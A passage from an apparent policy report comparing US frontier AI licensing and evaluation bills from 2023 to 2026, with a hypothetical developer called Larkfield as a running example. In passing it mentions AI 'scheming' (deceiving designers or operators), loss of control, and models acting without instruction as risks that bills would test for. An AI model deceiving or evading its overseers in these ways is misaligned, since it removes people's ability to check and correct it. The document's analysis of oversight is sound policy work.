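The bill also included the registry of high-performance chips that the group had proposed in 2023. Chilson reports that anyone who bought, sold, received or transported a single covered chip without the required form would commit a crime. That would be harsh on a university lab that bought one chip, and it seems unnecessary for finding runs that use thousands of them. Mowshowitz wanted the bill to specify which chips it covered.

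Tracking chips is most useful while large training runs need many of them in one place. Robins pointed to a recent Google paper suggesting that developers might train a frontier model on computers in many locations. Mowshowitz agreed that governments could eventually lose the ability to monitor developers by tracking chips. But he expected training across many locations to remain inefficient for some time, and he still favored going ahead with the bill.

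The heaviest criminal penalties, 10 to 25 years in prison, would apply to people who defied an emergency order, trained a model after the agency had rejected their application, knowingly broke a permit's conditions, or knowingly made false statements to get one. Prosecutors would have to prove intent or knowledge. An executive who knowingly signed a false chip count could go to prison, which would discourage lying in the parts of an application that the agency could not easily check.

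Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanor, with a sentence of six months to a year. Mowshowitz pointed out that the penalties give companies a reason not to apply, because a company that trains after a rejection would commit a felony, while one that never applies would risk much less. This is a flaw in a law that depends on developers to come forward.

The agency would have much broader powers in an emergency. The president could declare one for up to a year over an AI-related risk to national security, and only Congress could extend it. The government could then suspend permits, order safety precautions, limit access to hardware, impose a general moratorium and seize model weights. Chilson adds that officials could destroy hardware and software, remove people from buildings and call on the FBI and federal marshals.

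Seizing the weights would stop Larkfield's model only if Larkfield held every copy, and officials could not be sure of that without the access logs. The government would also then have a file that thieves want, and would need security at least as good as the company's.

Chilson wrote that the administrator could use emergency powers to shut down the frontier industry for six months without the president's approval. Green-Lowe answered that those powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Two months is long enough to cancel a release or ruin a training schedule, but the limit gives the president a prompt chance to overrule the administrator.

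Mowshowitz disliked states of emergency but defended these emergency powers. He thought that if a president became convinced that an AI system posed an imminent catastrophic threat, the government would act with or without a statute, and he preferred that it act under one. He acknowledged the opposing worry that a government with emergency powers will find reasons to use them. A written limit of one year would restrain a president only if Congress and the courts enforced it.

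### Open-ended discretion

The bill left most permit criteria to the agency, which would decide how to score applications and would update the criteria at least once a year. Some critics objected to this discretion more than to any single power. The scoring factors included an applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. Mowshowitz took this to mean that a company could follow every rule and still not be entitled to a permit. He thought it could lead to the agency denying one to Elon Musk, or shutting out newcomers generally.

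A test that gives marks for reputation and for a record of forecasting capabilities puts new companies at a disadvantage, even if every official is honest. Larkfield, as a new company, has neither, while a developer that has released five models has both. If the agency gave a quarter of the marks for these factors, Larkfield would need to score much higher on security and testing to match that developer. Senators worried in 2023 about protecting incumbents, and this test would do so in a subtler way.

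Mowshowitz nevertheless saw the case for letting officials use judgment, because a company's lawyers can satisfy any technical checklist while defeating its purpose. If officials could not ask whether a company was reckless, rules that worked against reckless companies would need to be much stricter for everybody. Robins likewise said the bill relied heavily on top officials embracing its spirit, and doubted that a narrower law could handle the unknowns.

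Several clauses would have made the discretion hard to check:

- **Speed.** Under the Congressional Review Act, major new rules normally wait 60 days so that Congress can consider them. The administrator could skip the wait to reduce a major security risk, although Congress could still strike the rule down.
- **Repetition.** That act also bars an agency from reissuing a rule that is substantially the same as one Congress rejected. Under the bill, a change of 20 percent in one important threshold or penalty would make it a different rule.
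- **Judicial review.** A court could not weaken a rule that tightened a definition or scoring criterion without clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

If Congress rejected a rule with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, for example, the agency could reissue it at 1.2 × 10^24, and Larkfield's smaller run would still fall under it. Mowshowitz called this "shenanigans" and wanted the clause removed. He was more tolerant of the other clauses because he didn't believe Congress could keep pace with AI. Under the review clause, Larkfield could defeat a needlessly strict rule within the agency's authority only by proving that a looser one was safe, and there is no agreed test for that.

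A commenter on LessWrong, where *RTFB* also appeared, objected that the agency could make permits harder to get almost at will but would need to make formal findings before making them easier. The commenter also counted at least 50 measures with no precedent in federal law and predicted that a bill with so many untried parts would fail somewhere. Chilson, too, objected that the rules would be easier to tighten than to loosen. He added that the agency would be funded by the fees and fines it imposed, which would give it a reason to impose them and weaken Congress's control over its budget.

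The bill contained some protections. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. The agency could pay 150 percent of normal federal salaries for many posts, which might help replace some of the recruits these rules excluded. Assigning panels at random would also stop a company or an administrator from choosing a friendly one, but it would make decisions less consistent.

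A regulator's discretion to set thresholds seems easier to defend than its discretion to judge applicants. A new computation threshold applies to every developer, so a company that suspects favoritism can at least see that its rivals face the same rule. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's low reputation score reflects poor security or poor relations with the government. Mowshowitz proposed turning more of the factors into fixed requirements. Fixed requirements suit protection against theft better than alignment, because an inspector can check whether a room is locked and who is on the access list.

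Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, attacked the bill's severability clause, which asks courts to amend any unconstitutional part of the law so as to keep as much protection as the Constitution permits. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute considered the whole scheme an unconstitutional prior restraint.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights would be very hard to reconcile with a deployment permit. Mowshowitz concluded that an open model fails five of the eight considerations he counted in the deployment rubric. Its developer cannot trace it, keep it out of particular countries, prevent later changes that make it riskier, shut it down, or promise that it will stay aligned, since users can train the alignment away.

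The bill required the agency to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits of open development, and ruled out automatic decisions. Mowshowitz thought this evaded the issue, arguing that any reasonable criteria would rule out publishing the weights of a model dangerous enough to be high-concern. A LessWrong commenter also wanted a firmer stand against dangerous open models.

Chilson claimed that open-source projects would have to verify and track the identity of every user and confirm that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false. He pointed out that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly, without disadvantaging them.

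His reply does not answer the main difficulty. A fee waiver does not help a developer who cannot recall a model, and a fair panel could still reject the application on the bill's own criteria. The better defense is that the bill would let developers publish many open models without a permit, as long as the models stayed in the medium tier. However, the agency would control how many models qualified.

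### The 2025 version: permits that rest on private audits

The Center for AI Policy published a revised bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, in April 2025. It would require developers to satisfy independent auditors that they had adequate safeguards against catastrophe before they could receive a deployment permit. A smaller agency, renamed the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audits and could demand further safeguards before issuing the permit (Center for AI Policy, 2025).

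Green-Lowe, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum that year, described the revision as a "more Republican-friendly scheme" with more private auditing and less bureaucracy and administrative law. He also argued that although some developers already hired outside evaluators, no law required an evaluation, so they could give the evaluators a prototype instead of the final model, or too little time. If an inadequate audit could block a release, he argued, developers and auditors would need each other's cooperation equally.

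This is a good reason to attach audits to a permit, but the scheme depends on officials who can tell a thorough audit from a poor one. Green-Lowe wanted staff with the technical skill to judge whether an audit was "accurate and complete". These staff would need to see some of the evidence behind the auditor's report, such as test transcripts, and occasionally repeat a test themselves.

The 2025 version would cover far fewer companies because it exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. Larkfield's run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP uses about 139 million chip-hours, which would cost between $200 million and $570 million at the rental prices that Kapoor and Narayanan quoted. Larkfield would therefore be exempt unless salaries, failed experiments and other runs also counted. Under the 2024 bill, the same model would almost certainly have needed four permits.

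The bill lets the administrator update its technical thresholds, including the definition of a "high-compute AI developer," as algorithms become more efficient. The narrower scope therefore still depends partly on the agency's discretion. Green-Lowe quoted the clause to a critic who thought the text too inflexible.

Hardware monitoring also became more limited. The government would receive reports from wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter, instead of recording every transfer of a chip. The largest data centers would have to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and know who their customers were.

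The announcement mentions deployment permits but not training permits. The security rules for data centers would reduce the risk of a model being stolen before release, but they would do less to address a company's own use of an unreleased model.

Liability would have covered some of what the auditors missed. The 2024 bill included strict liability, under which a developer can owe damages even if it was not careless, and did not accept open-source release as a defense. The 2025 version would let the federal government sue over major security risks, and let groups of people sue if they suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. Green-Lowe argued that the government will never know everything a company knows about its model, so the company needs a financial reason to act on what it knows.

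In *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy conceded that its revised bill was ambitious next to what Congress was discussing in mid-2025, but called it "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity. It also offered to help congressional offices split off smaller pieces of the bill. The group was by then running out of money. Green-Lowe warned in 2025 that it would close within 30 days without new donations, and later wrote that its funders had withdrawn. The 2024 version of the bill had no congressional sponsor when Chilson criticized it that summer.

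### Gladstone AI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute

The 2024 bill was closely related to Gladstone AI's Action Plan, a 284-page report that drew on conversations with more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI laboratories. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) presented an early version of the bill in March as corresponding to the fourth of the plan's "lines of effort", and praised the plan without endorsing every suggestion. The bill therefore shows what part of the plan might look like as a statute, but Gladstone AI did not necessarily want every power in it.

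"A Narrow Path", ControlAI's 2024 plan, proposes a national regulator with three kinds of license for developing and deploying frontier models. A developer would need a training license for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Larkfield's smaller run would fall below that threshold, and its larger one would be 20 times the threshold. This rule is simpler than the Center for AI Policy's tiers because the developer knows before training whether it needs a license. But a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would not need a training license, even if it unexpectedly scored 82 percent on a benchmark of dangerous capabilities.

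The regulator proposed by ControlAI would also assess threats and trends, and set security and safety standards for the design, development, deployment and monitoring of AI systems. The development standards would apply during a training run as well as at its end, so the regulator would need access to logs, premises and staff during the run.

The Future of Life Institute, which has also proposed tiered licensing, published a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026 that relies on the courts. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would have states treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. People harmed by a defective model could sue the developer, and courts could hold several companies in the supply chain jointly responsible. Larkfield would need no permission to train or release its model. Its internal test results could come out in a lawsuit,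 but only after someone had been harmed.

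## Federal bills on access to code, data and weights, 2024 and 2025

Before advocacy groups published their model laws, President Biden had already ordered frontier developers to report on their work. His executive order of October 2023 did not need a new statute because it used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. Two groups of senators later wrote bills that went further, and the second bill would entitle officials to ask for a model's weights.

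### The reporting duty of October 2023

The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. A company had to describe its training plans, state who owned and held the weights, and explain how it protected both from theft. It also had to share the results of adversarial tests, such as whether the model made biological weapons easier to build or could copy itself.

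The order required owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Larkfield's 50,000 chips sustain 2 × 10^19 operations a second, so its cluster would be covered only if the chips' theoretical peak were at least five times their sustained speed. Its planned run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be covered either way.

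In September 2024 the department proposed a rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would make the reports routine. According to law firm summaries, companies would have to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months (Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, 2024) and answer the bureau's questions (Steptoe, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*). An official who doubted Larkfield's chip count could therefore have asked about it before training started, but could not have entered the data center, examined the model or delayed the run.

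President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The rule had been proposed four months earlier. A president can end a reporting duty that rests on an executive order, but repealing a statute takes a vote of Congress.

### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

The first bill grew out of a framework that Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published in April 2024. Under the framework, as reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), developers would notify an oversight body before training a frontier model and obtain a license before releasing it. Low-risk models could qualify for open release, while riskier ones might be available only to vetted customers.

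The Romney, Reed, Moran, King framework covered the risk of AI helping people carry out biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that humans could lose control of advanced AI, commended the framework but wanted a wider scope. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argues that AI systems nobody can reliably control could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people.

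On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). They dropped the license, the tiers and the notice before training but kept the narrow scope.

The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, run by a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary with national security experience. The office could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on pay and appointment, and other agencies, including the National Security Agency, would have had to lend it staff. The bill would have authorized $50 million.

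#### Which models and data centers

S. 5616 defined a covered model as one that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, was accessible to users in the United States, and was either general-purpose or designed to produce outputs in fields such as biology, chemistry, nuclear development or cybersecurity.

Nobody outside Larkfield can use its model until release, so during its 116 days of training the company could have cited the condition about access to argue that it had no covered model and no obligations to the office. The senators probably intended otherwise, because they defined a developer to include anyone who takes steps to start a training run. A court would have had to reconcile the definitions of a covered model and a developer.

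The definition of a developer also included companies that only fine-tune a covered model. A startup that spent $1 million adapting a very large open model could have had the same duties as the company that built it, even though the bill's opening section calls on the government not to bar new entrants.

The bill used the 2023 order's threshold of 10^20 operations a second for data centers, but it would have required owners to report only their names and the facilities' locations. The order had also required them to report total computing power, which an official would need in order to check a developer's account of its training run. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have had to identify their foreign customers and report transactions that could threaten national security.

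#### What a developer would submit

While developing its model, Larkfield would have had to follow government standards for adversarial testing and for protecting its weights from theft, and report on how it did so. The office could have set up ways to verify the security measures, which might have led to site visits, but the bill gave it no right of entry.

Before release, Larkfield would have run an evaluation designed by the office and sent in the results with a written notice. The evaluation would have measured how much the model adds to a baseline of what a person could do without it. If 5 of 100 testers can plan a dangerous experiment using textbooks and the internet, and 15 can when they also have Larkfield's model, the model's contribution is the 10 extra testers.

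This approach deals with the missing audit standard better than the Blumenthal-Hawley framework did, because the office would have had to publish a test and a scoring rubric. But Larkfield would have run the test itself and had an interest in the score. The Under Secretary could have demanded any additional materials considered necessary for a review. That wording is broad enough to include code, transcripts and weights, though a company could have argued that officials don't need its weights to grade its answers.

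The bill also barred the office from requiring tests for any risk outside the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber categories. The evaluation might have shown that a model was good at hacking, but it would not have measured whether the model tended to do things nobody told it to do, which was MIRI's concern about the framework.

#### Review, refusal and penalties

After receiving the notice, the Under Secretary could have chosen whether to start a review. A review would have had to end within 90 days, and Larkfield would have heard the result within another five. The office could have prohibited release only if it found that the model posed insufficiently mitigated risks in the listed categories, and it would have had to explain why. Larkfield could then have asked for a second review, with the same deadline, and appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have had 90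 days to decide.

Larkfield's training took 116 days, and the first review would have raised the total time before release to as many as 211 days. A second review and an appeal could have added 185 more. The 90 days would have started only when the Under Secretary accepted the notice. The bill set no deadline for accepting it, so an overloaded office could have delayed a release without missing one.

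If the office did nothing, the company could go ahead. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) praises this "presumption of approval" as friendly to business. S. 5616 would therefore have given the government a veto rather than a licensing power in the sense used here. The bill also did not expressly require developers to wait for the review, although the department could have issued rules on timing. Without such rules, Larkfield could have sent its notice on a Monday and published its weights on Tuesday, and a prohibition 90 days later would have been useless.

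Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. The office could have fined companies up to $1 million a day for breaking any other requirement.

The bill was introduced too late to become law in that Congress, as the Center for AI Policy acknowledged the next day. The Center hoped the next Congress would build on it. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct.

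### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025, two years after their framework. The bill has five short sections. Its purpose, stated in the second, is to supply Congress with test data so that it can decide how to regulate AI.

#### Definitions

Section 3 covers any system trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Secretary of Energy can propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. This requirement would stop an agency from steadily widening its own reach, as critics feared the Center for AI Policy's bill would allow, but it would also make the threshold slow to change. If algorithms improved in the meantime, a rival could match Larkfield's model with less compute and fall outside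 the law.

The list of "adverse AI incidents" that officials would test for is much broader than in S. 5616. It includes loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming" (deceiving the people who design or operate the system) and significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets. This would satisfy MIRI's request for a scope beyond misuse. But the definition of loss of control includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, and ordinary chatbots do this every day. Testers would have to add some measure of severity to avoid recording mostly trivial failures.

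To "deploy" a system means to give anyone access to it outside the developer's custody, including by publishing its weights. A company that uses its model only internally has not deployed it.

#### The duty to hand over materials

Under section 4, each developer must take part in an evaluation program and give the Secretary, on request, the materials needed to run it. The bill lists the kinds of material:

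- **The underlying code.** Officials could read how Larkfield trained the model and how its filters work.
- **The training data.** They could check whether the model had seen their test questions, which was Marcus's worry in 2023.
- **The weights.** They could run white-box tests and repeat Larkfield's own tests.
- **The "interface engine or other implementation".** This presumably means the software that runs the model and connects it to users.
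- **Detailed information on training and architecture.** With this they could estimate the computation used and compare it with the company's figure.

The list in S. 2938 only gives examples of what the materials "may include", so officials could ask for others too. The bill provides the most complete white-box access of any proposal so far. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill might have given officials the same materials through its power to demand evidence, but S. 2938 lists them explicitly.

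The bill bans deploying an advanced system without complying with these duties. Violating the duties or the ban carries a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A 90-day violation would cost at least $90 million, and that minimum is 16 to 45 percent of the estimated $200 million to $570 million that Larkfield's run would cost at rental prices. The bill does not identify who would impose the fine or hear an appeal, and it leaves unclear how to count the days when a developer publishes its weights once and other people keep copying them.

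#### Classified testing and the plan for Congress

Section 5 gives the Energy Department 90 days to set up the program. The program would offer standardized, classified testing by people as skilled as sophisticated attackers, arrange independent assessments where feasible, and give each participant a formal report on the risks found.

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would also have to outline automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, which would address the difficulty of checking a developer's chip count. If the department took its full 90 days to start the program, its first plan would be based on at most 270 days of testing.

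The program would also develop options for controlling artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Coyle (2025) points out in *Review*, a post on a blog about chemical plant security, that the bill provides no new money.

| | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Department | Commerce | Energy |
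| Who runs the tests | The developer, using an official evaluation | The government, with outside assessors where feasible |
| Weights and code | Only as "additional materials" for a review | Named in the bill, on request |
| What blocks release | A finding of insufficiently mitigated risk | Failure to take part or to hand over materials |
| Deadline for officials | 90 days for each review | None |
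| Protection for what companies submit | The office must write procedures | None |

### How it works like a license

S. 2938 would make it unlawful for Larkfield to release its model until the company had met conditions that depend on what the Secretary asks for. The bill does not call this a license, and Larkfield would not apply for anything. But a careful company would want written confirmation that it had complied before it sold access to its model, and that confirmation would serve much the same purpose as a license.

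The department could also delay a release by asking for more material. If Larkfield sent its code and weights and the Secretary then requested five years of training data, Larkfield would have to supply the data or argue that the program didn't need it. The bill sets no deadline and gives Larkfield no appeal.

The department could not refuse a release because a model was dangerous. If its testers found that a model gave real help with a biological weapon, the company would receive a report on the danger and could lawfully release the model the next day. But a company that refused to hand over its training data could not release its model, even if the model was harmless.

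Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that a model could not go on sale until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", but the bill contains no such criteria. The mistake is easy to make, because a ban on release usually comes with a pass-or-fail test.

Coyle calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme". He accepts that it gives the department no power to regulate developers, but he thinks a duty to supply information, backed by penalties, would certainly become active regulation. He overstates the certainty, because a licensing system would need another act of Congress and the program has an end date. But the bill requires the department to recommend licensing requirements, so its sponsors were clearly preparing for licensing.

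### What the bill leaves out

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by a member of its governance team, calls the bill "a great first step". The author praises its provisions for disclosure before release, its attention to superintelligence and its plan for permanent oversight. However, the author worries that the plan need not address the development of superintelligence abroad, and that developers would not have to disclose anything before they start training a system or use it internally.

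The gap on training comes partly from how S. 2938 is drafted. The bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, and developers must answer requests whether or not they deploy anything. But the bill covers a system that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP. Larkfield would cross that threshold on day 58 of 116, and officials could arguably demand its checkpoints and logs from then on.

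The department would first have to know that Larkfield was training a model. S. 2938 does not require developers to report training runs, and the 2023 order that had required it was no longer in force. If Larkfield said nothing until release, the department would probably learn of the model from a press release or a leak. A single sentence requiring notice of large training runs would tell the department when to use its power to request materials.

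Officials would have no power to enter premises, a power also missing from the senators' 2023 framework. They could ask for Larkfield's logs but could not visit the data center to count its chips.

Officials also could not insist on interviewing staff. A request for "detailed information" might require Larkfield to answer written questions, but its lawyers would write the answers.

The absence of a pass mark looks more deliberate. The senators wanted data before rules, and there was no agreed safety test for general-purpose models. Companies also have less reason to cheat on a test when its result has no consequences. But if the government learned of a specific danger, it would have no power under this bill to act on it. A narrower rule could have avoided much of this problem by letting the Secretary block the release of a model found to give serious help with weapons of mass destruction,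 as S. 5616 would have done.

The bill also has no rules on protecting what companies hand over. Coyle notes that it would not stop the department from sharing the material or releasing it under the Freedom of Information Act. The risk of release is smaller than it sounds, because that act already exempts trade secrets and properly classified records. His concern about sharing within the government is stronger, because the bill limits requests to what the program needs but does not limit what officials may do with the material afterward.

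S. 2938 would not bar the department from passing a model to a military agency that wanted to use it. That would matter a good deal to a company asked for its weights by a department that is also studying nationalization. Congress could add a clause limiting use of the model to evaluation, with criminal penalties for officials who broke it.

### Government copies as a target for theft

A larger objection is that thieves would try to steal the government's copies. Anyone who took Larkfield's weights would have the product of a training run that cost at least $200 million, and an office that tested every frontier model would hold several such files. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary testing program could attract malicious actors by concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems. S. 2938 would make the transfer compulsory and extend it to weights.

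The added risk depends on the government's security. Suppose thieves have a 2 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from Larkfield, and the same chance of stealing the government's copy. Keeping both copies raises the total risk to just under 4 percent. If the government's copy is ten times safer, the total is about 2.2 percent, which many people would accept in return for independent tests. These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones. But a theft from the department could expose every company's model at once, rather than just Larkfield's.

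An employee or contractor with access could steal the weights by copying a file. The bill provides for classified testing, which implies cleared staff and restricted systems, but it does not state that the submitted weights would have the same protection.

The April 2024 framework listed the Energy Department as a possible home for oversight because of its national laboratories and long experience with classified information. Its Lawrence Livermore laboratory has also helped build a platform where utilities, grid operators and others upload AI models for adversarial testing, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. That experience is relevant, but the platform's users upload their models voluntarily, and a utility's model is a less tempting target than a frontier developer's weights.

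#### Testing without handing over a copy

Officials could instead test the model where it already is, using the secure room or restricted interface that Casper and colleagues proposed. Under S. 2938 the Secretary could ask for this kind of access, since companies must provide the materials only on request. A company could not insist on it, because the bill refers to providing the weights, not access to them.

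The ATOMIC Act, a later House bill from Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, follows this approach. The Energy Department's laboratories would test models for nuclear risks over seven years. Developers would have to provide "secure access" and technical information, and the bill would protect trade secrets, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. It would apply only to companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI development over five years, so it might not cover Larkfield.

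Testing on the company's premises has drawbacks for the government. Larkfield would control the machines, so it could see which questions officials asked and adjust its next model to them. Officials would also have to trust that the model they tested was the one on sale. They could reduce that problem by recording a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights file. They would still need to see the file that Larkfield uses to serve its customers to check that it matches.

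Classified tests are a more serious problem. To find out whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, testers may have to ask questions and grade answers using information that Larkfield's staff are not cleared to see. They could not type those questions into a system the company monitors, so they would need either a copy of the model in a government laboratory or a room at Larkfield that meets government standards for classified work.

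The sensible rule probably depends on the test. Officials could run ordinary tests on the company's premises and take a copy of the model to a laboratory when the test itself is classified. They could then delete the copy and keep its hash and the test results. Deletion would make it harder to investigate an old model after an accident, so Congress might also need to require the developer to keep its own copy. S. 2938 contains none of these rules, although the department could adopt many of them as policy.

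#### What developers have said

Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* and Nextgov's coverage of the bill's introduction quoted its sponsors but no developers, though Axios reported a White House warning that regulation could hamper innovation and help China compete.

OpenAI's 2026 agreement with outside assessors suggests that developers do not object to all outside inspection of code and training data. But OpenAI chose the assessors and the terms, whereas under S. 2938 the government would decide what it wanted and where to keep it. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, has urged caution even when access is voluntary. It told developers considering the 2026 government program to assess how much access officials would get and what safeguards would apply.

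A developer could also argue that its trade secrets are property under the Constitution, which is a separate question from whether the government can keep them safe. The security objection deserves serious attention even when a company raises it to avoid scrutiny, because a stolen model would harm the public as well as its owner. The objection supports stricter rules on storage and copying, but it is not a reason for officials to rely on the company's own account of its tests.

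### The bill in 2026

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. A year later, the bill had still not had a vote. After the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for one, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, and President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax.

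At a hearing on September 30, Hawley also called for a law making companies liable when they recklessly design AI agents that cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He had argued for lawsuits as a check on developers since 2023. He also rejected proposals to let AI companies help write their own regulations.

Congress had not passed S. 2938 by early December 2026, and the bill will lapse when the session ends in January 2027 unless both chambers approve it first. Democrats, Blumenthal's party, won majorities in both chambers in November and will control the committees that could take the bill up again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what form the new Congress's work on AI would take.

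## Licensing the auditors instead of the developers, 2024 to 2026

S. 2938 would bring a developer's code and weights into a federal department. Other proposals would leave them with the company and send in a government-licensed private examiner. Under these proposals, Larkfield could train and release its model without anyone's permission, but the firm examining Larkfield would need a license.

Supporters argue that private firms can pay staff more than a government office can and can change a test without waiting for a new rule. They add that officials would have to judge only a few examiners instead of every model. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted the idea to policymakers around the country, argues that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. It wants the law to set one public standard and let competing verifiers improve the methods. But officials would learn about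 a developer mostly from a firm the developer had hired.

### Audits and certificates in the states

California came close to requiring outside audits in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million, including Larkfield's. From 2026, a developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it was meeting the bill's safety duties. The auditor would have seen unredacted materials, listed any violations, assessed the company's internal controls and signed the report. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state attorney general on request.

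Under SB 1047, a state agency would have written rules on auditors' methods and independence, and any firm that met them could have done the audits without a license. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require audits.

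Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed that a government body license private organizations that had technical credibility and were independent of the industry. Each organization would write safety and security standards, and developers could choose to be certified against them. In return, the law would protect certified developers from tort claims (private lawsuits for harm) over other people's misuse of their models. If a customer used a certified developer's model to defraud pensioners, the victims could sue the customer but not the developer, unless the developer had itself been reckless or deceitful.

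Competition could push standards down, because a developer can choose whichever certifier is easiest. Under Ball's proposal, the government could revoke the license of a certifier that ignored violations, and the developers relying on it would also lose their protection from lawsuits. That gives Larkfield a reason to avoid a lax certifier, but only to the extent that it fears lawsuits. A company that keeps its model for internal use has no customers to misuse it, so it gains little from the protection. The proposal would also take away the right to sue that Hawley wanted to strengthen.

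California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a version of this bargain. State senator Jerry McNerney's original bill would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and given certified developers a defense against lawsuits for injury or property damage. Legislators amended the bill before Newsom signed it in 2026. He also signed AB 1405, which regulates the auditors. As introduced, it would have required them to register with a state agency, rather than obtain a license, before conducting AI audits that state law requires, and would have let the public report their misconduct.

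Illinois took a more direct route in 2026 with SB 315, a frontier safety law that includes outside audits. California, New York and Illinois all had frontier safety laws by that summer. Their penalties are modest, with total liability for an incident capped at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months to check whether they were following their own safety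 plans. It would also have frozen state laws on AI development. Both the audit requirement and the freeze would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The draft also covered workforce training, fraud and school curricula. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), so the sponsors split it up. On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan, with two more members from each party, introduced the frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

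The July bill added a second kind of examination, to judge whether a company's safety plan is good enough. It narrowed the preemption of state law to three subjects but removed its three-year limit. It also left out the draft's protections for whistleblowers, which the post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the draft's "best-thought-out provision." The post points out that the bill still sets up a confidential channel for anyone to report an incident. An engineer at Larkfield could use the channel, but the bill would not stop Larkfield from firing her for it.

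The draft would have given $300 million over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models. The July bill gives the job of licensing auditors to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and authorizes no money beyond developers' registration fees.

### Which developers the bill covers

The bill's duties apply only if a model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning by the developer. The bill then sorts developers by their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliated companies.

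| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
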